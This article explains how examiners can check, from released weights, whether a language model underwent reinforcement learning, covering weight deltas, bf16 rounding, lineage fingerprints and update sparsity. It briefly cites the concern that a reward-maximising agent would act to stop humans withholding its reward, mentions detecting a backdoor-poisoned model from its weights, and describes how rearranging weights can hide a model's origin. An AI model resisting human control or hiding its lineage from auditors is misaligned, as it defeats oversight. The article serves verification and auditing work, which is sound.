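# How to Tell from Model Weights Whether a Language Model Was Trained with Reinforcement Learning

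## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers train the model in stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example outputs. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own outputs, and training raises the probability of those that earn more reward. Both methods produce a file of the same size and format, with no field that records which one the developer used.

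Suppose a developer publishes a mathematics model with 1.5 billion weights and says it had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT). An examiner who wants to check this can download the checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights at one point in training, but the developer keeps the code, data and logs private. The examiner can only inspect the weights, run the model, and compare it with earlier checkpoints if anyone has published them. The main difficulty is that several measurable signs of reinforcement learning (RL) also appear after other kinds of training.

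Regulators have the clearest reasons to ask whether a model was trained with reinforcement learning (RL). *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed forbidding developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. It singled out long-horizon RL agents because an agent built to maximise reward has a reason to stop humans from withholding it. Such a rule would restrict agents but not tools, so applying it would depend partly on how a developer trained a given model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafted a treaty that limits the computation in training runs. Of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), it is the only one with a numerical limit, 10^23 arithmetic operations, for post-training, which means all training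 after the first general stage. In the European Union, the question arises in audits. *Annex XI* of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their "training methodologies and techniques", and *Article 92* empowers the EU's AI Office to evaluate a model when the provider's information is insufficient.

### How the stages of training differ

We can classify any training stage by who writes the text that the model trains on and what supplies the learning signal. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorts four kinds of training this way, and the table below extends the scheme to seven. A token is a word or a piece of one.

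| Stage | Who writes the training text | What supplies the learning signal |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Mostly people: web pages, books, code | The next token of the text |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | People or another model, in advance | Each token of the example answer |
| Preference optimisation (DPO) | Usually a model, in advance, with two answers to each prompt | A label for the better answer |
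| RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) | The model in training | A program that checks the answer |
| Agentic RL | The model in training, with replies from tools in between | Usually a check at the end of the task |
| Offline distillation | A teacher model, in advance | Each token of the teacher's answer |
| On-policy distillation | The model in training, here called the student | A teacher model's score for each token |

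A small family of real models studied by Yu and colleagues, beginning with Qwen2.5-Math, covers most of these rows. Pretraining uses a very large body of text and adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token at every position more probable. The resulting checkpoint is the base model. Given the prompt "What is 17 × 24?", a base model may well continue with another exam question, because exam questions often follow one another. SFT applies the same rule to prompts paired with answers. If the example answer is "17 × 24 = 408", training raises the probability of each of its tokens.

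DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, made the next member of the family by offline distillation. It trained the small Qwen model to reproduce worked solutions generated by its large model, DeepSeek-R1. The resulting model is officially named DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which Yu and colleagues shorten to R1-Qwen. This training method is SFT, so a developer can truthfully describe R1-Qwen as "only SFT", even though DeepSeek had trained the teacher with RL.

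Preference optimisation needs an invented case. Take two stored answers to the same problem, one that reaches 408 and one that reaches 398. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one, and measures both against a frozen copy of the starting model. For one pair, training minimises

−log σ( β [ log p(good)/p₀(good) − log p(bad)/p₀(bad) ] ),

where p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ the probability under the frozen copy, σ the logistic function, and β a constant that sets how far the model may drift from the copy. The model writes nothing while this goes on. Usage differs here, and an examiner should settle it with the developer before looking at a single weight. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, count DPO among the RL algorithms, even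 though they mark it as not on-policy, meaning that the text does not come from the model in its current state. "RL" below has the narrower sense of training on the model's own outputs by reward, which leaves DPO out.

DeepScaleR is R1-Qwen trained further with RLVR. A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to one problem, say eight, without being given a worked solution to copy. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, 408, and awards 1 for a match or 0 otherwise. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so a right answer gets +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in right answers and lowers the probability of those in wrong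 answers, in proportion to the advantages. When all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the reward signal.

Agentic RL applies the same idea to tasks that take many steps. Wolfe's *Agentic RL* contrasts it with static tasks, in which the model gives a single response to a prompt. An agent might write a short program, call a tool to run it, read the output and correct a mistake before answering. Apple's *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* describes agents that learn directly in the digital environment where they call software interfaces on a user's behalf. The reward may come only from a check at the end of a long task, as in *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026).

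On-policy distillation begins as RLVR does, with the student model writing its own answer. A teacher model then computes next-token probabilities at each position in that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. If the student writes "17 × 24 = 3", the teacher will have put most of its probability on "4" after the equals sign, so training corrects the student at that token. In RLVR, the training signal would show only that the whole answer was wrong. Yu and colleagues examined a version of R1-Qwen trained by on-policy distillation with DeepScaleR as the teacher, and found that its weights had changed much as they do under RL.

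### Weight deltas, bf16 and singular values

To see what a stage did, an examiner subtracts. For each matrix of weights W, the weight delta is

ΔW = W(examined) − W(reference),

where the reference checkpoint is whichever earlier one the examiner compares against. It need not be the base model, and the choice matters a good deal. Subtract R1-Qwen from DeepScaleR and the delta holds the RL stage alone. Subtract Qwen2.5-Math instead and it holds the distillation as well. Yu and colleagues measured the distillation delta at about 11.9% of the size of the weights it started from, and the RL delta at about 0.07%. Against the wrong reference, the trace of RL is a small ripple on a change more than a hundred times its size.

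The number format also affects which weight changes appear in a delta. Most developers release weights in bf16, which stores each number in 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent (the power of two), and seven for the mantissa (the digits that follow). Seven bits allow 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, so the gaps between values grow with the size of the weight. Near 0.02 the gap is about 0.00012, while near 0.001 it is about 0.000008. If training adds 0.00005 to both weights, the smaller one moves by six or seven steps, but the larger one is unchanged in the released file because the change is less than half a gap and gets rounded away. Rounding therefore contributes to update sparsity, the share of weights that are the same in both checkpoints. Yu and colleagues put both checkpoints into bf16 and then convert them to 32-bit numbers before subtracting,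 so that the subtraction adds no further rounding.

A delta can also be described by the directions in which it stretches its inputs most, which singular value decomposition finds. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) turns the input (1, 1) into (4, 4), which is four times as long, and the input (1, −1) into (2, −2), which is twice as long. Any matrix can be broken down into a set of perpendicular input directions, the perpendicular output directions it sends them to, and the factors by which it stretches them. These factors are called singular values, and here they are 4 and 2. The directions with the largest singular values are the principal directions, so the principal direction of this matrix is (1, 1).

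Two small deltas to that matrix show why an examiner would bother:

- Rows (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1). All four weights change, yet the delta does nothing to the input (1, 1). It has a single nonzero singular value, 0.2, so its rank is one, and it avoids the principal direction of the original matrix entirely.
- Rows (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1). Half the weights stay as they were, but the delta stretches every direction equally. Both singular values are 0.1 and the rank is two.

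So the number of weights that changed does not settle how many directions the change spans, and an examiner has to measure both.

### Three questions inside one declaration

The claim "This model had only SFT" can be true in one sense and misleading in another. In the narrow sense, it means that the checkpoint's weights never received RL updates, including in any earlier checkpoint it was trained from. If a developer runs further SFT on DeepScaleR and describes only that step, RL still helped shape the published weights.

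Whether a model was trained with RL is a separate question from whether its skill derives from RL done on another model. R1-Qwen received no RL updates, but it learned its style of reasoning from a teacher that did. This should concern anyone who treats SFT as the safe option. *The loss of control of AI* (Cohen, 2026) lists imitating humans among the ways to avoid the dangers of RL. But R1-Qwen imitates an RL-trained model, so the argument for imitating humans does not obviously apply to it.

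A further question is whether the RL was agentic. On the Center for AI Policy Podcast, Cohen said that current chatbots are technically reinforcement learners, though not very strong ones, if they have had any RL from human feedback, where the reward reflects people's ratings of answers. A rule triggered by any RL update would therefore cover many ordinary chatbots. Addressing the concern about long-term planning requires distinguishing agentic RL from other RL. DeepScaleR, for example, was trained with RL on mathematics problems, which differs considerably from training an agent to pursue a goal through dozens of actions. Training can also be agentic without RL. TCOD-B2F, one of the models that Yu and colleagues analysed, learned household tasks in a text simulation through on-policy distillation, in which the training signal came from a teacher model.

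### What the examiner holds

How much an examiner can find out depends on access. At worst, the examiner has only the final weights and nothing to compare them with. Interpreting weights alone is hard, partly because many different settings compute the same function. For example, reordering the hidden neurons in a layer and adjusting the next layer to match changes the position of the numbers but not the model's behavior. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) introduces networks that take another model's weights as input and ignore such reordering. On small test models, these networks had half the error of earlier networks of the same type at locating the weights that fine-tuning had modified. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), AI models looked for a poisoned language model (one with a planted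 response to a trigger phrase) by reading weights as plain text, without running any code. OpenAI's Astra identified a small model poisoned during its original training in all 10 runs, but one poisoned by later fine-tuning in only 7. The fine-tuned model differed from the clean model by small changes spread over all its weights, and post-training of any kind tends to present the same problem. None of the runs identified the trigger phrase.

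A reference checkpoint helps because it lets the examiner compute a delta. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned groups of models from the same starting point, some to comply with harmful requests, some to refuse them and some on harmless tasks. They then scored an unknown delta by its position relative to the average delta of each group. Over 760 checkpoints from four model families, the score followed the share of harmful examples in the training data with rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992. In a matched control, they kept the prompts identical and switched only the target answers from compliance to refusal. The scores still differed, so the delta reflected the behaviour that the training aimed at rather than exposure to harmful prompts. However, every model in these tests was trained with SFT, and distinguishing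 two aims within SFT is a different task from distinguishing SFT from RL.

A series of checkpoints saved during training is the best evidence to have. Mukherjee and colleagues followed one run of PRIME, an RL algorithm, and found that 72% of the weights never received an update, 20% ended up changed, and 8% received updates that cancelled out. An examiner with only the first and last checkpoints would have counted that 8% as untouched. Scher (2026) suggests in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that inspectors could check an organisation's records against its released models. With intermediate checkpoints, they could do the same for each stage of training.

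Few developers publish such a series, so an examiner would normally need legal power to get one. Article 2 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since the summer, lists model weights among the things an evaluation may require. It does not mention earlier checkpoints, but it allows for "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", which seems to include them.

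## Finding which base model a checkpoint descends from

A weight delta shows how training changed a model only if the model descends from the reference checkpoint. Subtracting the wrong reference produces no error, because any two matrices of the same shape have a difference. Treated as single long vectors, the weights of two models trained from separate random starts are nearly perpendicular. The difference between perpendicular vectors of equal length is √2 times as long as either, so the delta would be about 141% of the size of the weights. The delta from DeepScaleR's RL stage was 0.07%. An examiner who subtracted an unrelated model would therefore get a delta about 2,000 times too large, produced almost entirely by the two separate pretraining runs.

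Developers' declarations are often not enough to identify the base model. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, has a field for the base model, but developers can leave it blank and the site does not verify it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a count in which more than 60% of the models on the site documented no parent.

The lineage test that takes the least compute is the cosine between two models' weight vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *HuRef* that the direction of a model's weight vector barely changes during continued pretraining, SFT or RL from human feedback. Descendants of LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, kept a high cosine with it, while independently trained models had a cosine of almost zero. When Zeng and colleagues added a penalty for this similarity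 during SFT, the model's abilities deteriorated quickly as the cosine fell. A developer can hide a model's origin more easily by rearranging the weights, which requires no training.

### Different weights, same function

Take a feed-forward layer, in which a matrix W₁ carries the input X to the hidden neurons and W₂ carries their output onward. Reordering the neurons means shuffling the columns of W₁ and the rows of W₂ in the same way. If P is the matrix that does the shuffling and σ the function that each neuron applies to its input, then

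σ(XW₁P) PᵀW₂ = σ(XW₁) W₂,

because σ treats each neuron separately and PPᵀ cancels.

Attention layers allow rotations as well. An attention layer computes how much one token draws on another by taking the dot product of a query vector and a key vector, which the matrices W_Q and W_K produce. If the query is (2, 1) and the key is (1, 3), the score is 5. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (−1, 2) and (−3, 1), whose dot product is also 5. Building that rotation into W_Q and W_K changes the weights but not the scores. Most current models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, so only rotations compatible with that scheme preserve the scores. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked out in *AWM* which changes remain possible. Besides these rotations, a developer can reorder the dimensions of the token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside the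 model), flip their signs or rescale them all, provided the downstream matrices change to match.

After any such change, a delta computed position by position compares each weight with a stranger. The examiner has to realign the matrices first. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, start from the two embedding matrices, E and E′, restricted to tokens that both vocabularies contain. They compute the rotation Ũ that brings E closest to E′, then look for the reordering P that most resembles Ũ. The quality of the match gives a p-value, the probability of so good a match between unrelated models:

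p = d! · exp(−[Tr(PŨᵀ)]² / 2),

where d is the number of embedding dimensions and Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The factor d! is the price of having searched through every possible ordering. With d = 4,096, a perfect match has a trace of 4,096, and the formula already drops below 1 at a trace of about 245. Once the examiner knows the transformation, applying its inverse to the other matrices makes subtraction meaningful again.

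There is no reason to expect ordinary training to transform the weights in ways that leave the model's function unchanged. Moving the weights in such a direction also leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient has no component in that direction. Zhang and Goldstein concede that this argument is not exact for Adam, the usual optimiser, but in almost all real cases, including every model in the benchmark they used, the transformation between base and checkpoint was the identity. An examiner can therefore usually subtract the base model's weights directly from the checkpoint's after a quick check.

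If the check finds a rotation, some of the evidence is permanently lost. A reordering can be undone exactly, but a rotation can't be if the developer saved the rotated weights in bf16, because saving them rounds every weight again. By a rough calculation, this rounding alone changes the weights by about 0.15% of their size, twice the RL delta of DeepScaleR. It also makes a count of unchanged weights useless.

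### HuRef and AWM

HuRef avoids realignment by multiplying matrices together so that the transformations cancel. Let X hold the embeddings of a set of tokens, P be a reordering of the embedding dimensions, and C any invertible matrix slipped in between queries and keys. The altered model then gives

(XP)(PᵀW_QC)(C⁻¹W_KᵀP)(PᵀXᵀ) = XW_QW_KᵀXᵀ,

which is the same matrix that the original model gives. Two similar products cover the rest of the attention layer and the feed-forward layer. The test takes the cosine between the products from two models. HuRef also has a version for developers who will not show their weights. They publish an image computed from the products, together with a cryptographic proof that they computed it honestly, and models with a common base yield similar-looking pictures of dogs.

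AWM realigns what it can and then uses a similarity measure that ignores the remainder:

1. It computes the cosine between every embedding dimension of one model and every embedding dimension of the other, over the tokens they share.
2. It finds the one-to-one pairing with the largest total cosine, ignoring signs, and then reads off which dimensions had their sign flipped.
3. It applies that pairing to W_Q and W_K in each layer and compares them with the other model's by centred kernel alignment (CKA).
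4. It averages the results over all layers.

For two matrices X and Y with centred columns, the basic form of CKA is ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It depends on how the rows within each matrix resemble one another, so rotating or rescaling either matrix does not change it.

Zeng and colleagues tested AWM on 60 pairs of a base model and its descendant and on 90 unrelated pairs. The highest score for an unrelated pair was 1.5 out of 100, while Llama2-7B and its chat version scored 99.93. HuRef did as well on models that had only SFT or RL, but failed after heavy continued pretraining. Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Math-7B by training Qwen2.5-7B on another trillion tokens, and HuRef's score for that pair was only 0.28 standard deviations from the average for unrelated models, compared with 178 for AWM. AWM is therefore the better choice for tracing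 DeepScaleR's ancestry back past Qwen2.5-Math.

### Layer statistics and the Pangu dispute

The parameter distribution fingerprint (PDF) is much cruder. It reduces the attention matrix in each layer to a single number, the standard deviation of its entries. These values form a curve across the layers. To compare two models, the method rescales their curves and computes the correlation between them. Later training changes the curve little, and the two models' matrices don't have to be the same size.

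In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI used this statistic to accuse Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the group found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' curves and put the usual range for unrelated models at roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied the accusation. The repository with the analysis was taken offline, and the international press covered the dispute while no neutral party could rerun the comparison.

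Later measurements cast doubt on the range of scores that the accusation relied on. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) reports PDF scores for 27 pairs of models from different organisations. Fifteen pairs scored above 0.7, and five scored above 0.927. Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B, which are not thought to be related, scored 0.956. A score of 0.927 is also low for a simple descendant, since the paper's 20 pairs with a common base all scored at least 0.997. But Pangu Pro MoE was not accused of being a simple descendant. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer holds many alternative subnetworks, and Qwen2.5-14B is not, so deriving one from the other would have meant restructuring the network and then training it at length. In the AWM comparison, the PDF statistic detected only eight of ten models restructured in this way at a 1% false-alarm rate. A score of 0.927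 therefore fits Huawei's account and the accusers' about equally well, and should not have persuaded anyone by itself. Tests that realign the matrices and then compare them entry by entry would have been much more informative.

modelDNA is partly a response to that episode. The tool samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model over the internet, where a full download of a 7-billion-weight model takes about 15 gigabytes, and compares the sample with 37 base models. It combines four signals: the standard-deviation curves, the small vectors of gains and biases, the cosine between sampled weights, and the largest singular values. The output is a probability, printed next to the scores that unrelated models get. At 0.90 or above the tool reports descent, and between 0.50 and 0.90 it declines to decide. Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on 15 models whose makers had documented their parentage, each against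 eight candidate bases. It named the right parent for all 13 models that had one among the candidates and raised no false alarm on the other 107 pairings. That is a small test, and the threshold leans deliberately towards missing a descendant over accusing an innocent developer.

### A p-value from shuffled neurons

To interpret a similarity score, one has to compare it with scores for unrelated models, and a poor comparison set was the central problem in the Pangu case. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives a test that needs no such set. Its null hypothesis is that two models started from independent random weights. Before training, every order of the hidden neurons is equally likely. The usual training algorithms treat all neurons alike, so shuffling the neurons before training gives the same model as shuffling them afterwards. A shuffled copy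 of the first model is therefore exactly as probable as the original. If the second model started independently, it should resemble the original no more than it resembles the shuffled copies, except by chance.

The examiner measures the similarity between the two models, shuffles the first model T times, and measures again each time. If k of the copies are at least as similar to the second model as the original is, then

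p = (k + 1) / (T + 1).

If none of 99 shuffled copies matches the original, p is 0.01. To get smaller values without millions of shuffles, Zhu and colleagues pair each neuron in one model with its closest counterpart in the other and test whether the pairing preserves the neurons' order. For independent models, the pairing is a random shuffle, whose statistics are known exactly. They then combine the p-values from separate layers into one. The guarantee against false alarms depends only on how the first model was produced, so an examiner who uses the candidate base as the first model and trusts its training does not need to trust the suspect model's developer.

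The test covered 21 models of the Llama-7B design and gave negligible p-values for all 69 related pairs, even when the descendant had trained on a further 750 billion tokens. When compared with Llama-2-70B, the leaked model Miqu-70B from the French company Mistral had a p-value of 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest number the software could represent, while Llama-3.1-70B had a p-value of 0.57. Two models trained by the same recipe on the same data, but from different random starts, tested as independent. Comparing the models' outputs worked much worse, since CodeLlama, a descendant of Llama-2-7B, differed from it more than some unrelated models did.

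Shuffling the neurons after training defeats this version, because it checks their order. For that case, Zhu and colleagues use the fact that current feed-forward layers have two input matrices whose outputs are multiplied neuron by neuron, so reordering one requires reordering the other in the same way. The examiner pairs up the neurons of the two models twice, once using each matrix's outputs, and checks whether the two pairings agree. This test gives no exact guarantee, but over 141 unrelated pairs of models the results were spread about evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be for unrelated models. The results stayed tiny for related pairs, even when the researchers replaced a feed-forward layer with one retrained from scratch.

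### Singular values, Trace and subspace alignment

Rotating or reordering a matrix leaves its singular values unchanged, so they can serve as a fingerprint. *Ghost in the Transformer*, by Wang, Ma and colleagues, uses the singular values of products of attention matrices, chosen so that the transformations cancel. *SELF* (2025) adds eigenvalues from similar matrices built from W_Q and W_K. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, by He, Chen and colleagues (2026), uses one feed-forward matrix per layer and computes how many directions its singular values are effectively spread over. Singular values of 4 and 2, as in the earlier example, count as about 1.9 directions. These counts are averaged within eight stretches of the model's depth, giving eight numbers per model, and the score for two models is the squared correlation between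 their sets of numbers. In the main comparison, the nine pairs from the same family scored at least 0.973 and the 14 unrelated pairs at most 0.229. With only eight numbers per model, a score can be fairly high by chance, since two sets of eight independent, normally distributed numbers have a squared correlation above 0.5 about one time in twenty.

Chen, Shang and Liu's Trace score also keeps one number per matrix:

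t(W) = √tr(WᵀW) = √(Σ σᵢ²),

where the σᵢ are now the singular values. The matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) has t = √(16 + 4) ≈ 4.47. For each kind of matrix c (four in the attention layer, three in the feed-forward layer), the values from the first layer to the last form a curve τ_c. If the models differ in depth, interpolation stretches the curves to the same length. The score is the correlation between the two models' curves, averaged over the seven kinds:

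S(a, b) = mean over c of Corr(τ_c(a), τ_c(b)).

Trace is closely related to the PDF statistic but is applied to more kinds of matrix. The sum of the squared singular values equals the sum of the squared weights, so when the weights average close to zero, as they generally do, t is the standard deviation times a constant. The constant does not affect a correlation.

Chen and colleagues sort pairs of models into three groups. Independent-origin pairs come from different organisations, same-series pairs are different sizes of one model generation, and shared-base pairs have a common pretrained ancestor. The 27 independent-origin pairs averaged 0.311, with a maximum of 0.622. The ten same-series pairs averaged 0.650 and ranged from 0.451 to 0.930. All 20 shared-base pairs scored 0.997 or more. The paper's total of "over 110" pairs counts each of these 57 twice, the second time with a little random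 noise added to the weights. The noise hardly changed the shared-base scores, but it lowered the score for Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B from 0.617 to 0.029, so same-series scores look fragile. An examiner looking for a reference checkpoint only needs to separate shared-base pairs from the others, and the gap between 0.930 and 0.997 is enough for that. AWM and PDF also made no errors in separating them.

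When models share a base, every Trace score is close to 1, so Chen and colleagues add a second measure, subspace alignment. For each matrix, they take the 256 principal directions on the output side, U_a in one model and U_b in the other, and compute C = U_aᵀU_b. The singular values of C are the cosines of the angles between the two sets of directions, and all equal 1 if the sets span the same space. The score averages the three smallest cosines in each layer, then the three worst layers, then the seven kinds of matrix. It deliberately measures the worst alignment, and its level depends on how many cosines are averaged. For the model in the second row below, averaging the 20 smallest cosines instead of three would give 0.979.

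| Reference | Compared model | Trace | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT on 5,200 examples | 1.000 | 0.976 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT on 52,000 examples | 0.998 | 0.889 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.998 | 0.823 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Tulu 3, after SFT | 0.998 | 0.783 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Tulu 3, after SFT and DPO | 0.999 | 0.783 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Tulu 3, after SFT, DPO and RL | 0.999 | 0.787 |
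| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.999 | 0.401 |
| Qwen3-14B | UniReason, SFT version | 0.999 | 0.358 |
| Qwen3-14B | UniReason, RL version | 0.997 | 0.356 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.999 | 0.184 |

More SFT data lowers the alignment, so the score responds to the amount of training. The lowest rows are harder to interpret because Alibaba had already post-trained the models it calls Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B. It publishes the pretrained checkpoints separately, with "Base" in their names. The 0.184 therefore compares two post-trained models, and may reflect undoing one round of post-training as well as adding another. The UniReason scores are suspect for the same reason. SFT and RL are unlikely to rotate the weights by the same amount, but two models that both started from the Base checkpoint would show the same large distance from the wrong reference.

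The fingerprints differ in which disguises they see through:

| Test | Neurons reordered | Queries and keys rotated together | Queries doubled and keys halved in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of the raw weights | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| HuRef | Same | Same | Same |
| AWM | Same | Same | Same |
| PDF and Trace | Same | Same, or nearly | Changes |
| Singular values of invariant products | Same | Same | Same |
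| Subspace alignment | Changes | Changes | Same |

Subspace alignment, like the delta itself, is safe to use only after realignment.

### From a family to one reference checkpoint

Most of these tests identify a model's family more reliably than its exact parent. He et al. scored DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at 0.985 against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although DeepSeek built it from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. modelDNA reports a tie when a model matches both Mistral-7B-v0.1 and v0.3. A tiny p-value rules out that two models started independently, but it can't distinguish a parent from a child or a sibling.

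To choose within the family, the examiner can subtract each candidate's weights from the checkpoint's and compare the sizes of the deltas. DeepScaleR's delta from R1-Qwen is far smaller than its delta from Qwen2.5-Math, which points to R1-Qwen as the immediate parent. The examiner usually needs release dates to tell which of two models came first, because the delta between them is the same size in either order. If the developer never published the immediate parent, the examiner has to use the nearest public ancestor, and the delta will combine the changes from every training stage since.

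Identifying a checkpoint's base model does not show how the checkpoint was trained. In the AWM tests, Zeng and colleagues found that descendants were on average 354 standard deviations from unrelated models for ten SFT models, and 355 for ten models they class as RL, four of which were trained with DPO. A good lineage test is nearly insensitive to post-training, because otherwise it could not match post-trained models to their bases. Lineage also does not identify a teacher model. Zhu and colleagues count a model as independent of another even if it learned from the other's outputs, provided that its weights were randomly initialized separately. R1-Qwen's weights, for example, descend from Qwen2.5-Math and show no trace of descent from its teacher, DeepSeek-R1.

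## Counting the weights that changed

Once the examiner has the right reference checkpoint, the simplest measurement is to count the weights that differ from it. This can be done from the two files without running either model. Published counts usually show few changed weights after RL and many after SFT. The apparent size of the difference depends on the counting rule, and some exceptions to this pattern are important for an examiner.

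### The procedure

1. Match the tensors, the named arrays of numbers that make up a checkpoint. The examiner pairs those with the same name and shape and lists any without a partner, such as an embedding matrix that the developer enlarged to add tokens.
2. Confirm the precision in which each file stores its weights.
3. Convert both files to bf16, then to 32-bit numbers, and subtract.
4. Choose a rule for when two weights count as equal, and write it down.
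5. Count the changed weights in each matrix and in the whole model.

Update sparsity is then

s = 1 − (number of weights that changed) / (number of weights compared).

If 300 million of 1.5 billion weights changed, s is 80%.

The second step matters because precision can reverse the result. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) compared a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights before and after single updates during RL. Only 0.54% of the weights stayed the same in the 32-bit copy that the training program keeps, but more than 99% did in the bf16 copy. A developer can also save bf16 values in a 32-bit file, which the examiner can detect because the last 16 bits of every number will be zero.

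Counting the changed weights in each matrix separately shows whether the developer froze part of the model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured a model after RL with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices, and found no changes in the embeddings, the output head (the last matrix, which scores possible next tokens) or the normalisation layers. A single figure for the whole model would average those parts with the rest.

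### When two weights count as equal

Mukherjee and colleagues treat two weights as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001, whatever their size. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, a different group from the one that devised the shuffled-neuron test, object that the gaps between bf16 values grow with the weight. Under their rule, w and ŵ are equal if

|ŵ − w| ≤ 0.001 × max(|w|, |ŵ|).

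Two different bf16 values always differ by at least 0.39% of the larger one, so for files in bf16 this test amounts to requiring identical bits.

If a weight near 0.001 moves up by one bf16 step, about 0.000008, the released file records the 0.8% change, but the weight counts as unchanged under the fixed tolerance. In a more extreme example from Zhu and colleagues, a weight doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002, a change of more than 100 steps, and still counts as unchanged.

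The opposite error, counting a weight as changed when its bf16 value is the same, can occur with larger weights in files that haven't been rounded to bf16. Suppose the reference weight is 0.02 and the examined weight, stored in 32 bits, is 0.020015. The difference exceeds 0.00001, so the weight counts as changed, yet both numbers round to the same bf16 value. Rounding both files first prevents this error but not the one for small weights. On rounded files, the fixed tolerance can therefore only overstate sparsity, and only by missing changes in weights smaller than about 0.002.

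The overstatement varies a lot between models. When Mukherjee and colleagues tightened the tolerance to 0.00000001, the share of weights counted as unchanged fell from 80.8% to 52.5% for a Mistral model trained with PPO, an older RL algorithm than GRPO. For DeepSeekMath, which was trained with GRPO, it fell only from 68.5% to 68.1%.

Research groups also report different figures for the same model. Zhu and colleagues found that 53.8% of DeepScaleR's weights were unchanged from R1-Qwen. Using the fixed tolerance, Wu, Li and colleagues found 77.4% (*Sparsity Curse*, 2026) and Yu and colleagues found 77.9%. The difference in rules may not explain the whole gap. On bf16 files, the two rules can give different results only for weights below 0.002, so nearly a quarter of the model's weights would have to be that small for the rules to account for it. Perhaps one group rounded a 32-bit file and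 another did not, so an examiner should report the rounding along with the rule.

Other rules count even larger changes as no change. In *PRISM* (2026), a weight counts as unchanged if it moved by less than 1% of its own value. By that rule, RL left more than 93% of the weights unchanged, while mid-training (a late stage of pretraining on selected data) changed more than 90%. *What Broke & Why* counts a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of its matrix. When RL was used to train all the weights of a 14-billion-weight model, none moved that far.

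The table gives the smallest change in a weight that counts as a difference between two bf16 files, assuming a matrix whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.02.

| A weight has changed if it moved by | Used by | Weight near 0.001 | Weight near 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any amount visible in bf16 | Zhu and colleagues | 0.000008 | 0.00012 |
| More than 0.00001 | Mukherjee and colleagues | 0.000015 | 0.00012 |
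| At least 1% of its value | *PRISM* | 0.000015 | 0.00024 |
| More than 1% of the standard deviation | *What Broke & Why* | 0.00021 | 0.00024 |

A sparsity figure is nearly meaningless without the rule for counting a weight as changed, and an examiner should compare it only with figures obtained by the same rule.

### Ten models and seven algorithms

Mukherjee and colleagues drew attention to update sparsity by comparing published checkpoints from before and after training they classify as RL. With the fixed tolerance, between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights counted as unchanged.

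| Model | Algorithm | Writes its own training text? | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | Yes | 68.5% |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | Yes | 77.0% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | Yes | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | Yes | 86.0% |
| Mistral ORPO 7B | ORPO | No | 76.9% |
| Llama-3 8B | KTO | No | 81.2% |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | No | 81.4% |
| Llama-3 8B | SimPO | No | 86.5% |
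| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | No | 95.2% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | No | 96.0% |

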